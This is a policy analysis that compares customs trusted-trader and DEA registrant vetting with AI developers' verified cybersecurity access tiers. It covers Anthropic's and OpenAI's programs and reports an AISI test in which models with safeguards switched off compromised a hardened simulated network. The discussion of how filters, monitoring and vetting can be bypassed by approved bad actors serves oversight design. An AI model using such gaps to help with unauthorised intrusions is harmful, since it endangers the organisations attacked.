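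CBP's records also contain 166 suspensions and removals, which GAO equates to 35% of the 480 members. But GAO found 30 apparent duplicates among these records and seven cases in which a record was missing, and it judged the data too unreliable for its purposes. Without the duplicates, the share would be closer to 28%. Neither percentage shows whether CBP was strict or lenient, because nobody knows how many of the 480 were at fault.

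One of the five files concerned an air carrier involved in a seizure of prescription medicine in September 2021. Staff noted that they would not analyse the incident, gave no reason and took no action. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023, and in three more during the suspension. CBP reinstated it in April 2024. Another incident occurred that same day, and by the end of the fiscal year in September there had been 76. GAO found no sign that CBP took further action during that time.

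Part of the jump after reinstatement may come from the change in what CBP recorded that year. A large airline will also have more incidents than a small one because it carries more. But CBP had no written criteria that could explain why 37 incidents led to a suspension and 76 did not. GAO picked the five files at random rather than seeking out bad cases, but five are too few to show how common such cases are.

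CBP officials told GAO that they had never estimated how much staff time incidents would take, partly because they did not expect members to be involved in any. Incidents averaged about 440 a year, and the same staff also had thousands of validations to carry out. Any trusted-customer program runs the risk that staff who have vetted a customer will come to treat the approval as evidence that there is nothing to find.

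The law requires CBP to review the security criteria every year, but CBP had updated them only once since 2001, in 2020.

CBP has since acted on all six of GAO's recommendations, and GAO closed them between February and May 2026. The program now has criteria for immediate suspension, partial suspension and removal, and a table that matches types of incident to penalties. Every quarter, staff will check a random sample of incident records, including those from field offices and members' own reports. GAO based the closures on CBP's new plans and procedures, so it is too early to know whether staff will treat a case like the air carrier's differently.

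### Why the 1 percent figure proves little

CT Strategies, a trade consultancy, argued that the 1% figure supports CBP's treatment of members as lower-risk. Members accounted for over 51% of US imports by value in fiscal 2023, so if value were the right measure, non-members would have about 100 times as many incidents per dollar of goods.

But value is the wrong measure, because one container of electronics can be worth more than thousands of parcels, and each parcel is a separate opportunity to smuggle something. Express consignment carriers, which deliver door to door, were involved in 81% of all the incidents. Excluding those incidents leaves about 41,000. If none of the members' 2,200 incidents involved express shipments, the members' share rises from 1% to about 5%. It would be lower if some did.

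The share also varies greatly by type of transport. Entries for member carriers equal about 4% of all incidents for air, 6% for sea and 64% for rail. These figures are rough because the two sets of records use different categories. The rail figure in particular may include people who crossed the border on trains, whom the seizure database leaves out unless officers also seized something. Even so, a share that varies this much by type of transport is weak evidence about membership in general.

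A more basic problem is that CBP finds most smuggling through inspections, and it inspects members less often. Suppose that members and non-members each send 100,000 shipments, and that 100 in each group contain drugs. If officers randomly inspect 4% of non-members' shipments and 1% of members', they will find about four drug shipments from non-members and one from members. Members will seem four times as safe even though both groups smuggle at the same rate. These numbers are invented, but any program that inspects its members less will produce this effect to some degree.

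Even if members do have fewer incidents, the program may not be the reason. Companies choose whether to apply, and those with good security have the least to fear from a visit. They might have been just as careful without joining. In that case the program would still help CBP decide whom to inspect, but it would not make cargo safer.

CBP could get better evidence by inspecting a random sample of members' and non-members' shipments at the same rate and comparing what it finds, which would show whether members are safer. It could also follow the same companies from before they joined until some years afterwards to learn whether joining makes them safer.

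An AI developer with a verified tier would face the same problem, since filters that permit more will also flag less. The developer could run the general tier's filters on a random sample of requests from both tiers, without blocking anything. Verified users would probably trigger the filters more often because their legitimate work looks dangerous, so people would have to review the flagged requests before comparing the tiers.

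### One European status, many national practices

The European Court of Auditors audited how the EU's program worked between 2019 and 2022. Its auditors visited Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, Spain and the Netherlands, examined files there and surveyed approved companies across the EU. They found the approval process sound. They reviewed 25 applications without finding a major problem, and 82% of the companies that answered the survey said the process had met their expectations.

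However, the five countries did not agree on who should fail. EU law bars companies that have committed serious or repeated violations of customs or tax rules, but it does not define "serious" or "repeated". In the Netherlands, a violation was serious if it could bring at least four years in prison. Bulgaria based its threshold on the size of the fine, set at 25,000 leva (about €13,000) for customs violations. Denmark, Ireland and Spain decided case by case. A company that one country would refuse might therefore win approval in another, and that approval is supposed to count throughout the EU.

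The procedure for consulting other countries was also flawed. A customs authority considering an application sometimes has to ask its counterparts elsewhere in the EU what they know about the company. If they don't answer within 80 days, the company counts as having met the criteria in question. Authorities in 15 countries failed to answer 94 of 1,071 such requests, or 9%. A company with a bad record could therefore gain approval because a busy office didn't reply. An AI developer that asks an applicant's university or employer for confirmation should treat silence as a missing answer, not as confirmation.

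Approved companies did not reliably get the benefits the program had promised. Only 60% of those surveyed had noticed fewer inspections, and only 35% had received priority when customs selected their goods. One of the five countries halved its inspections of approved companies, while another did not always take their status into account. This weakens the program, because companies have little reason to accept extra duties without benefits in return.

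Monitoring was uneven too. All five countries planned to visit approved companies at least every three years to check their security, but some of the plans left out the other criteria. When a company's branch in another country broke the rules, the authority that had approved the company did not hear about it. New EU rules in 2016 required countries to reassess all 14,707 existing approvals by May 2019. One of the five fully reviewed only 40% of its companies, so the rest kept their status without being checked on every criterion.

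The auditors also found that nobody was properly measuring whether the program worked. The EU's indicators included the share of trade involving approved companies and the share of inspections carried out on them. Countries supplied the data voluntarily, and no indicator had data from every country. The program had no numerical targets.

The auditors still concluded that the program makes trade easier and supply chains safer, and said that approved companies commit far fewer violations than others. This may be true, but the indicators they examined could not establish it. Here too, inspecting approved companies less would make them appear to commit fewer violations.

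In its reply, *The Authorised Economic Operators*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, accepted all the recommendations, with reservations. It said it could not commit to the content of future laws. It also pointed out that national governments were responsible for granting the benefits, coordinating the monitoring and recording the results, and that it could watch this work but not control it. The program is uneven largely because the EU writes the rules and 27 customs administrations apply them.

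### Honouring another country's approval

Under mutual recognition, one country's customs agency accepts another's approval of a company and gives that company some of the benefits that members of its own program receive. A European exporter with security approval should then face fewer inspections in the United States without needing separate US approval. According to GAO, CTPAT had 19 such arrangements covering 45 countries by July 2025, including one with the EU.

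Before the EU signs an arrangement, the Commission compares the two programs on paper and joins the other country's officials on visits to companies to see how the officials apply their rules. It also checks how the two sides will exchange data and protect personal information. All the member states must agree. By the end of 2022 the EU had concluded nine such arrangements, including those with the United States in 2012 and China in 2014. The one with Andorra was not working because the two sides were not exchanging data.

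Mutual recognition spares companies a second examination, but if one country mistakenly approves a smuggler, its partners will also inspect that smuggler less. Each agency therefore has to keep checking that the other's program is as good as it was when they signed the agreement. The European Court of Auditors found that the European Commission had no systematic way of doing this. The Commission visited some partners or held regular meetings with them, but it did not consistently review how their programs had changed.

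In practice, the European countries gave foreign approvals too little weight. Of the five that the auditors visited, only the Netherlands automatically loaded other countries' approved companies into its customs system. Elsewhere, companies had to point out their status themselves. Even then, Spain recognised approvals from other EU countries only if the company was registered as a taxpayer in Spain, and Bulgaria did not recognise them at all.

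AI developers might want a similar arrangement, so that a security firm vetted by one company could use another's models without applying again. They would have to agree on what the vetting covers. They would also need to tell each other immediately when they suspend a customer, or a firm that lost access to one company's models could keep using another's.

### What the EU reform changes

The EU has since rewritten its customs law, partly in response to these findings. The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), dated August 24, sets out the new text. The European Parliament approved the reform on September 16, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter customs rules with new fees and oversight* (2026).

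Customs authorities will have to check at least every three years that each authorized economic operator still complies. They should watch companies established in the EU for less than three years especially closely. The operators must also monitor themselves continuously. National authorities will report their decisions and checks to a new EU customs authority, which should make it harder for one country's findings to go unnoticed in another. The text also clarifies that if an authority misses the deadline for deciding on an application, the application counts as refused and the company can appeal.

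The reform also creates a higher status, the Trust and Check trader. These companies will have to meet criteria that build on those for authorized economic operators, and they will have to give customs access to the electronic systems that record their compliance and the movement of their goods. In return, they may be able to release goods into the EU without customs taking any action, and to pay duties later. According to the Council of the European Union, other companies can keep the existing status and its benefits.

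Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that companies will be able to use the EU's new central customs database voluntarily from March 2031, and that it should become compulsory for all of them by March 2034.

Access to a trader's systems could address one of the auditors' main worries, because officials could notice changes without waiting for a visit. But the trader still creates the records. Officials can spot a shipment that appears in the warehouse system and is missing from the customs declaration, but if the trader has mislabelled a box in both, they have to open it to find out what is inside.

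## How do registrant systems track dangerous drugs from seller to buyer?

In the United States, manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies, prescribers and researchers must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) before they handle controlled drugs, so the government can identify the buyer and seller in any lawful wholesale sale. Trusted-trader programs, by contrast, are optional, and a company that doesn't join can still import goods but faces more inspections. Drug sellers must also watch for suspicious orders and report them. During the opioid epidemic, many sellers neglected this duty, and the DEA received sales data late, lost track of reports and seldom used its strongest powers.

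### One shipment, from order form to database

Suppose a pharmacy wants to buy oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, from a wholesaler, and both already have DEA registration numbers. Oxycodone is in Schedule II, which has some of the strictest rules of the five federal schedules for controlled drugs. Before selling it, the wholesaler must make a good-faith inquiry to confirm that the pharmacy's registration allows it to have the drug, as DEA describes in a proposed rule, *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (Federal Register, 2020).

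The pharmacy orders on an official numbered form or through an electronic system. DEA updated its rules for the electronic system in October 2025. The paper form carries the supplier's registration number, and DEA moved in 2021 to let either party fill that number in, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *Rule clarifies process for completing new DEA registration form* (2021). The pharmacy can authorise particular employees to sign orders by giving each a power of attorney, as FDA Law Blog's *DEA Fine Tunes Power of Attorney and DEA-222 Requirements* explains. The form therefore links the order to a person as well as a business.

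The wholesaler checks the order with its own screening system. If nothing looks wrong, it ships the drug, records the sale and reports it to ARCOS, DEA's database of controlled-drug transactions. The report identifies the pharmacy by its registration number. Reports are due by the 15th of the month after each quarter ends, so DEA may not learn of a January 5 sale until April 15.

DEA sees much less once the drug reaches the pharmacy. State databases record who prescribed it and which patient received it, and each state decides how easily DEA investigators can access those records. Vermont gave law enforcement no access, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019).

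### The seller's duty to be suspicious

Since 1971, federal rules have required sellers to run a system that identifies suspicious orders. The rules give as examples orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern. A 2018 law clarified that other factors can also make an order suspicious, including what the seller knows about the customer. Sellers must report suspicious orders and must not ship drugs that are likely to be diverted.

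DEA gives sellers the job of identifying suspicious orders because they know their customers best. But sellers also make money from those customers, and the Federal Register notice lists many ways they avoided the work. Some had no screening system. Others sent DEA a list of their largest buyers, or reported orders as suspicious and filled them anyway.

Two companies had checks that achieved little. Southwood Pharmaceuticals sold hydrocodone, another opioid, to internet pharmacies. At first it checked only that the pharmacies had a licence and a registration, and it kept shipping after DEA told it that they were probably breaking the law. Masters Pharmaceuticals had a better-designed system, in which software held unusual orders until staff investigated them, but the staff did not investigate.

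The consequences were worst in places like West Virginia. Between 2007 and 2012, wholesalers shipped 780 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills to the state, where 1,728 people died of overdoses involving those two drugs. A closed system can let through that many pills when every buyer has the right paperwork, although these figures don't show how many were diverted.

In 2006, the DEA warned sellers that they could not rely on a buyer's registration and ignore suspicious circumstances around an order. The same should apply to a verified tier of AI access. If a filter flags requests from an approved security firm, the firm's approval should help a reviewer interpret them, but it should not be a reason to close the case.

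A wholesaler sees only its own sales, so even a careful one can miss a pharmacy that buys too many pills by dividing its orders among several suppliers. DEA has the combined data, and by early 2018 it had built a tool that showed sellers how many other companies had sold a given drug to a prospective customer in the previous six months. A year later, DEA added the amount each company had sold, without naming the companies.

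### Report at once, or investigate first

DEA's 2020 proposal would have given a seller two ways to handle an order that raised suspicion. The seller could refuse the order and report it immediately, or hold it and investigate for up to seven calendar days. If the seller found a satisfactory explanation for every suspicious circumstance in that time, it could ship the drugs without telling DEA. Otherwise, it would have to refuse the order and report it. In every case, the seller would have to keep a record for two years of what looked wrong, what it did and why it reached its decision.

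DEA's proposal was meant partly to reduce the number of reports. DEA estimated that it received about 339,000 a year between 2014 and 2018, many about orders that the seller later investigated and filled. It assumed that under the proposal sellers would clear 80% of the reported orders and report only the other 20%, or about 68,000 a year. DEA based this split on its general understanding of the business and informal conversations with companies, so the true share could be quite different.

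Fewer reports would be easier to read, and each would matter more. But a company with a financial interest in the sale decides whether the explanation is good enough. If the company is too easily satisfied, DEA won't find out unless it inspects the company's records. Masters had a very similar procedure on paper.

The proposal's outcome is unclear. DEA's list of its rules and notices from June to early December 2026 contains no final version, but it does include a 60-day notice with the same title, dated July 29. Agencies publish 60-day notices to invite comments on paperwork requirements. Even without a final rule, the 2018 law requires sellers to identify and report suspicious orders, and it required DEA to set up a central database for the reports.

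### Late data, lost reports and unused powers

In 2019, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reviewed DEA's use of this system between fiscal years 2010 and 2017 and concluded that DEA had been slow to respond to the opioid epidemic.

Late and incomplete sales data were part of the problem. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so DEA often waited a full year for all the data it needed for an analysis. An official explained that a problem emerging in 2018 might not become visible until 2019. ARCOS also left out nine opioid compounds, including tramadol, which medical examiners in Florida had detected in 949 overdose deaths. It had no data on orders for benzodiazepines, sedatives that people often take with opioids.

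The suspicious-order reports were in a worse state. DEA had created a national database for them in 2008, but the rules required companies to send reports to local field offices, and nobody copied those into the database. The database had reports from eight of roughly 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. All eight had broken the rules before and had signed agreements to report directly to headquarters. When the Inspector General asked several field offices for the remaining reports, staff could not find them.

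This made the national count almost meaningless as a measure of how common suspicious orders were. Reports to the central database fell from 447,140 in 2014 to 102,434 in 2018, and DEA attributed the fall to the expiry of these agreements (Federal Register, 2020).

Better data would not have solved everything, because DEA already knew that supply was growing. The agency limits how much oxycodone manufacturers may produce each year, and it raised that limit from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013. It made its first large cut, of 25%, in 2017.

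DEA also made less use of its strongest power, the immediate suspension order, which stops a registrant from handling controlled drugs while the case continues. It issued 59 of these orders in fiscal 2011 and 6 in fiscal 2017. Officials said that DEA's lawyers became more careful after a federal judge criticised the agency's evidence in a 2012 case, and that some investigators were reluctant to bring cases because they and the lawyers got on so badly. They also said that a crackdown on Florida pain clinics had inflated the earlier numbers.

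The Florida explanation accounts for only part of the fall in orders. The state received 65 of the 142 orders that DEA issued between fiscal 2010 and 2012, but only one in the next five years. In the rest of the country, the average still fell from about 26 orders a year to about 8. A 2016 law that made the orders harder to justify can't explain the fall either, since most of it happened before the law passed.

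The review also found a gap that any program approving organisations could have. If one corporation bought another that owned a registered pharmacy, it could take over the registration and order as much oxycodone as it liked without submitting a new application or notifying DEA. An AI developer could close this gap by making approval lapse when a company changes owners, unless the new owner applies.

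### The 2026 audit of practitioners

In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General returned to the subject with its *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners*. The audit covers doctors and other health professionals, who make up the great majority of registrants and pay $888 for a three-year registration.

New applicants get a substantive but quick review. A DEA specialist checks the address and Social Security number, looks up the applicant on the state licensing board's website, and searches one DEA database and two commercial ones for warning signs. The specialist should refer anything worrying to an investigator. In July 2025, DEA had 81 specialists for the whole country. Over the three fiscal years to September 2024, specialists handled more than 672,000 applications, which at that staffing level is about 11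 per person per working day, on top of their other duties. Supervisors generally did not check the results.

DEA's computer system approved most renewals, about 1.5 million over the same period, without a second review by a specialist or investigator. The Inspector General blacked out parts of the explanation in the public version, but wrote that DEA was relying on applicants' good faith. Officials could not find any documented assessment of the risks of approving renewals this way.

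The auditors then checked the state licences of 300 practitioners, 30 from each of ten states, as a specialist would. Of these, 297 had active licences and three had expired ones. Eight had arrests and periods of probation on their state licensing records. DEA's rules required staff to refer all eight applications for further review, but staff had referred only two. The sample was not random, so these figures can't be projected onto the other 1.9 million practitioners.

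Since June 2023, a law has required nearly all practitioners to complete eight hours of training on treating addiction. Applicants tick a box to confirm that they completed it, and they have to show a certificate only if a DEA investigator later requests one.

The DEA had fewer than 700 investigators, or one for more than 2,700 practitioners. Its annual inspection plan didn't set a number of visits to practitioners, and it generally investigated them only after a complaint or a tip. Earlier, in 2019, the criticism had been that field staff spent so much time on scheduled inspections of manufacturers and distributors that they had little left for the pharmacies they suspected. An agency this short of staff will be open to criticism for neglecting either routine inspections or suspected violators.

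DEA accepted all five of the audit's recommendations but objected to the term "auto-approved". It argued that renewal is a structured process in which applicants complete a six-part form and read a legal warning. The Inspector General replied that the term came from DEA's own documents. DEA's argument also doesn't answer the criticism, because it describes what applicants must do without showing that anyone checks the form.

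In February 2026, DEA reviewed the cases of the six practitioners whom staff had failed to refer and found no adverse actions relating to controlled drugs, but the auditors were still waiting for the evidence. DEA also added practitioners to its 2026 inspection plan without explaining how it had decided how many to add. It said a federal hiring freeze prevented it from filling its vacant specialist posts.

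### Does registering everyone lead to thin vetting?

DEA treats large and small groups of registrants differently under the same law. At the time of the Inspector General's 2019 review, it inspected manufacturers and distributors before registering them and again every few years. It rarely did either for doctors, dentists and pharmacists. Some of the difference is justified because a manufacturer handles far more drugs than a dentist. But an official told the auditors that practitioners had no scheduled inspections because of a staff shortage.

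Compulsory registration also makes refusal harder. A foreign chip plant that failed to get validated end-user status could still get licences, but a doctor without a DEA registration cannot prescribe controlled drugs at all. DEA must therefore offer an applicant a hearing before refusing, and prove its case. Because each refusal takes so much work, an overstretched office will tend to approve doubtful applicants.

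Yet thin vetting let through few obviously ineligible people. The 2026 audit cites a 2016 GAO study that compared 1.4 million registrants with records of deaths, prison sentences, warrants and state licences. It found 864, or about one in 1,600, who were potentially ineligible or posed a higher risk. DEA can rely on a light check because state boards have already examined these people, but an AI developer vetting a security researcher usually has no state licence to look up. Neither study could detect a doctor with a clean record who sells prescriptions.

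More vetting at the start might not have prevented the worst failures. Distributors, which shipped the pills to West Virginia, were among the most closely examined registrants. Voluntary programs don't necessarily vet better either. CTPAT, for example, at first gave companies benefits as soon as they applied. How well a program vets seems to depend mainly on the number of applicants per staff member, so a popular AI program could have the same problem even if joining were voluntary.

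### What an AI version of the report would contain

DEA's proposal lists seven items for every suspicious-order report, and each has a reasonable counterpart in AI.

| Suspicious drug order | Suspicious use of a verified AI tier |
|---|---|
| Buyer's registration number | The customer's identifier, with the workspace and individual user |
| Date of the order | Date and time of the requests |
| Seller's registration number | The developer, and any company reselling the model |
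| Drug, strength and quantity | The model, its safeguard settings, and the kind and amount of help requested |
| Order form number | The approval under which the customer was working |
| Transaction number | A reference to the stored session |
| Why the order is suspicious | Why the requests are suspicious, with any explanation from the customer |

An AI developer's report would need an eighth item, whether the model answered. Under the proposal, a wholesaler would not have shipped an order it reported. But an AI developer may notice a pattern only after the model has answered most of the requests, so investigators would need to know what the customer already has.

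Size and frequency would be less useful as warning signs for AI requests than for drug orders. A small town can use only so many painkillers, so a tenfold increase in a pharmacy's orders needs explaining. But a security firm that sends ten times as many requests as usual may just have left a program running overnight. And a single answer about altering a virus could be more dangerous than thousands about reading logs.

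The developer can make up for this by reading each request and answer as they happen, whereas a drug wholesaler knows what it sold and to whom but can't watch the pharmacist hand over the pills. With Larkfield, the invented security-testing firm, the developer could watch a tester go from mapping a hospital's network to writing an exploit for it. It still wouldn't know whether the hospital had agreed, or what the tester did with the exploit outside the session.

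It also wouldn't know what Larkfield was asking other developers' models. A shared service modeled on DEA's tool for wholesalers could partly solve this. It could show each developer how many others had approved a customer and how many had reported it, without naming those developers. The developers would first have to agree on what counts as a report and how to keep clients' confidential data out of reports.

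They would also have to decide who receives the reports. A drug wholesaler reports to the agency that registered the buyer and can revoke the registration. A developer that runs its own verified tier is both seller and registrar, so most reports would go to its own staff, and the company earns money from the customers being reported. An outside body could check how the staff handle the cases if all the reports go to one place and somebody reads them.

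In the earlier example, a program has 3,000 members who each send thirty requests a day. If filters flagged 1% of those requests, staff would have to review 900 a day. DEA estimated that a seller would need 15 minutes to write up each order it had investigated and cleared. At that rate, the paperwork alone would take 28 full-time staff. A developer would do better to group the flagged requests by customer and session before having staff investigate them.

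## How do AI developers vet security researchers?

OpenAI and Anthropic each let security professionals apply for a verified tier in which the models refuse less often. Both companies ask for more evidence when the work involves breaking into systems, and both keep their most permissive access for organisations. The two companies write their own entry rules, whereas the DEA applies rules that come from law. Both companies publish very little about whom they turn away.

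### What applicants submit

Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program on October 6, 2026, and it now has three tiers. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access, the tier that Larkfield wanted, adds exploit development and authorised break-ins. Specialized Access is for teams that test the likes of power grids, flight software and the systems that move money between banks.

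Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic asks them for a physical photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and a description of their work, and it aims to answer within two days. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. At the next tier, Red Team Access, applicants must also show evidence of competence. A company with its own testing team must document its security program, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government, and the applicant must explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access.

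Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. This limits the harm of wrongly refusing someone, but it also gives dishonest applicants repeated chances to improve their paperwork.

OpenAI started its program in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak. In August it introduced two tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and vulnerability research. Individual adults can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI may ask an organisation about its security capabilities, the work it plans and the account it will use. The answers become part of the organisation's contract with OpenAI, so a false answer could put the organisation in breach.

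### What approval unlocks

Anthropic gives every tier its strongest models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, but varies the kinds of work those models will help with. OpenAI also varies which models become more permissive. A Blue member gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and some older models, but normally faces the same restrictions as any other customer on GPT-6.2 Astra. Earlier in 2026, when the program centred on GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave verified defenders more precise safeguards on that model. Approval therefore gives independent researchers less extra help from the best model OpenAI sells than it did earlier in the year.

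| Tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of flaws | No exploit development |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Exploit development, authorised break-ins | 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, with US government involvement in the review | Tests of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | 25 users, and no access through third-party platforms |
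| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals from the newest general models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | No use in products for customers |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations that get a separate approval | A model trained for security research | A required security setup, which OpenAI verifies |

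Some uses are off limits even to members. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and physical damage. When it launched its program, OpenAI ruled out stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

Both companies limit where and how members can use their access. Anthropic excludes its free plan. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers many companies' models, it admits only organisations that already have an exemption from data retention, because Bedrock does not yet let people review flagged activity. OpenAI bars members from building Daybreak into anything their customers use, though it runs a separate program for partners. OpenAI lets members test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. For Larkfield, this might be simpler than Anthropic's second approval, but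 OpenAI also forbids "customer-facing workflows", and its guidance doesn't make clear whether a penetration test for a hospital counts as one.

Neither program's page lists excluded countries, but Anthropic does consider location. In an earlier October version of its rules, Anthropic said it weighs an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to provide access. An honest security firm may be no more able to defy its government than the validated end-users in China were. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

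### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the first users of its strongest security model itself, before most defenders could apply for access. *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on April 7, gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and said it did not plan to release the model generally.

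In June Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also joined. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a wider release.

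By August, Anthropic was selling a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, in its general tier. In October, six months after the first partners started, it opened Mythos models to anyone who could pass its checks for Defense Access.

Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access, the strictest tier, and did not need reapproval to use current models. Other applicants for that tier must show that they are authorised to test critical systems, but Anthropic had chosen many of the Glasswing partners because they maintain widely used software. Anthropic can justify the shortcut by saying that it already knows these organisations well, but a company that needs a model to scan its own code may not need help attacking a power grid.

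### What outsiders can check

The published figures are mostly rough counts of members, such as Glasswing's 200 or so partners by the summer. The companies' program pages give no numbers for refused applicants, suspended members or discovered misuse. GAO could criticise CTPAT because the customs agency had to open its records, poor as they were, but nobody outside these companies can assess a verified AI tier in the same way.

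Members have confirmed some of what approval allows. Ridge Security (2026), which makes automated tools for security testing, announced that Anthropic had verified it in May and that its researchers could now do exploitation work that Claude normally restricts. Such announcements are also advertising, and firms that Anthropic rejected have little reason to publicize it.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so that they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards. Those tests can show how much harm a wrongly approved customer might do, but not how often OpenAI approves such customers. Measuring that would take something like a test with fake applicants.

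### The Zero Energy test

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on December 1, 2026, reports that two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. This result makes approving the wrong person for access look more dangerous.

Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps and, unlike in its earlier tests, planted no weak path for a model to find. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. It had to work out how to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers. The models designed experiments,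 combined what they learned from different systems and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its previous simulated networks.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete one of its earlier tests, a small and weakly defended network, but succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

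Several conditions helped the models:

- AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards.
- The network ran automated security software, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alerts.
- A set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, was off because it worked badly in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's setup let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones.

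The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. Cloud security tools might have made the attack harder, but careless users and forgotten machines would probably have made it easier.

With safeguards on, the general tier should be much less useful to an attacker. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Members of a verified tier still face some safeguards, so the AISI result overstates what approval gives them. But they face fewer than the public does, and an approved criminal no longer needs to trick the model into the kinds of work the tier allows.

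OpenAI rates both models "Critical", the level above "High" in its safety framework, and AISI said its results support that rating. OpenAI says a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second ability. The evidence for the first is more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category.

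### Do defenders need a head start?

Anthropic justifies Glasswing by arguing that models can now find flaws faster than nearly all human experts and that attackers will soon have similar models. If software makers search first, they can fix many flaws before anyone exploits them. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have patched both.

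By the summer, partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic figures in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). The figure does not measure how many of those flaws were fixed. A flaw stays open to attackers until someone writes a patch and the people running the software install it.

The head start from a restricted release is also short. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AISI analysis in which open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months previously. AISI cautioned that the analysis could not show whether open models would match the more recent jump with Mythos Preview. If they match it at the same pace, Glasswing's six months were close to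 the longest head start a restricted release can give.

Events since then partly support the argument. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June and that attacks had not risen to match. Early access may have contributed, but so may better models that everyone could buy.

By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency attributed the falling cost of these attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Early access for large software makers does little for a company that hasn't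 dealt with a well-known weakness. Such a company needs help with ordinary maintenance, and the general tier already offers much of that help.

Anthropic has also tried to spread the benefit by selling a model's findings rather than full access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but can't give it other instructions. This reaches many defenders without a separate security check on each. It carries less risk of misuse, but some remains because attackers can also use a list of flaws, and anyone can obtain a copy of open-source code. The company describes the service as scanning code that the customer owns, so its safety depends partly on how well Anthropic can enforce that limit.

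### Small firms and independent researchers

The entry rules favour organisations that already have credentials. A researcher working alone can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, which cover checking a flaw but not the more offensive work. But at Anthropic's next tier, a testing firm can qualify with a recent credit in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so a very small company with one good discovery might get in more easily than Larkfield. It would still have to meet the same security conditions, which cost a small firm proportionally more.

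Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models hamper security teams while they are responding to an attack, when their opponents face no such limits. He writes for Talos, the security research group at Cisco, which was one of Glasswing's launch partners, so the objection doesn't come only from organizations outside the program. A verified tier helps with this if the team joined before the attack. A hospital that discovers an intruder and applies on Friday night will wait about two days for Defense Access, if Anthropic meets its target.

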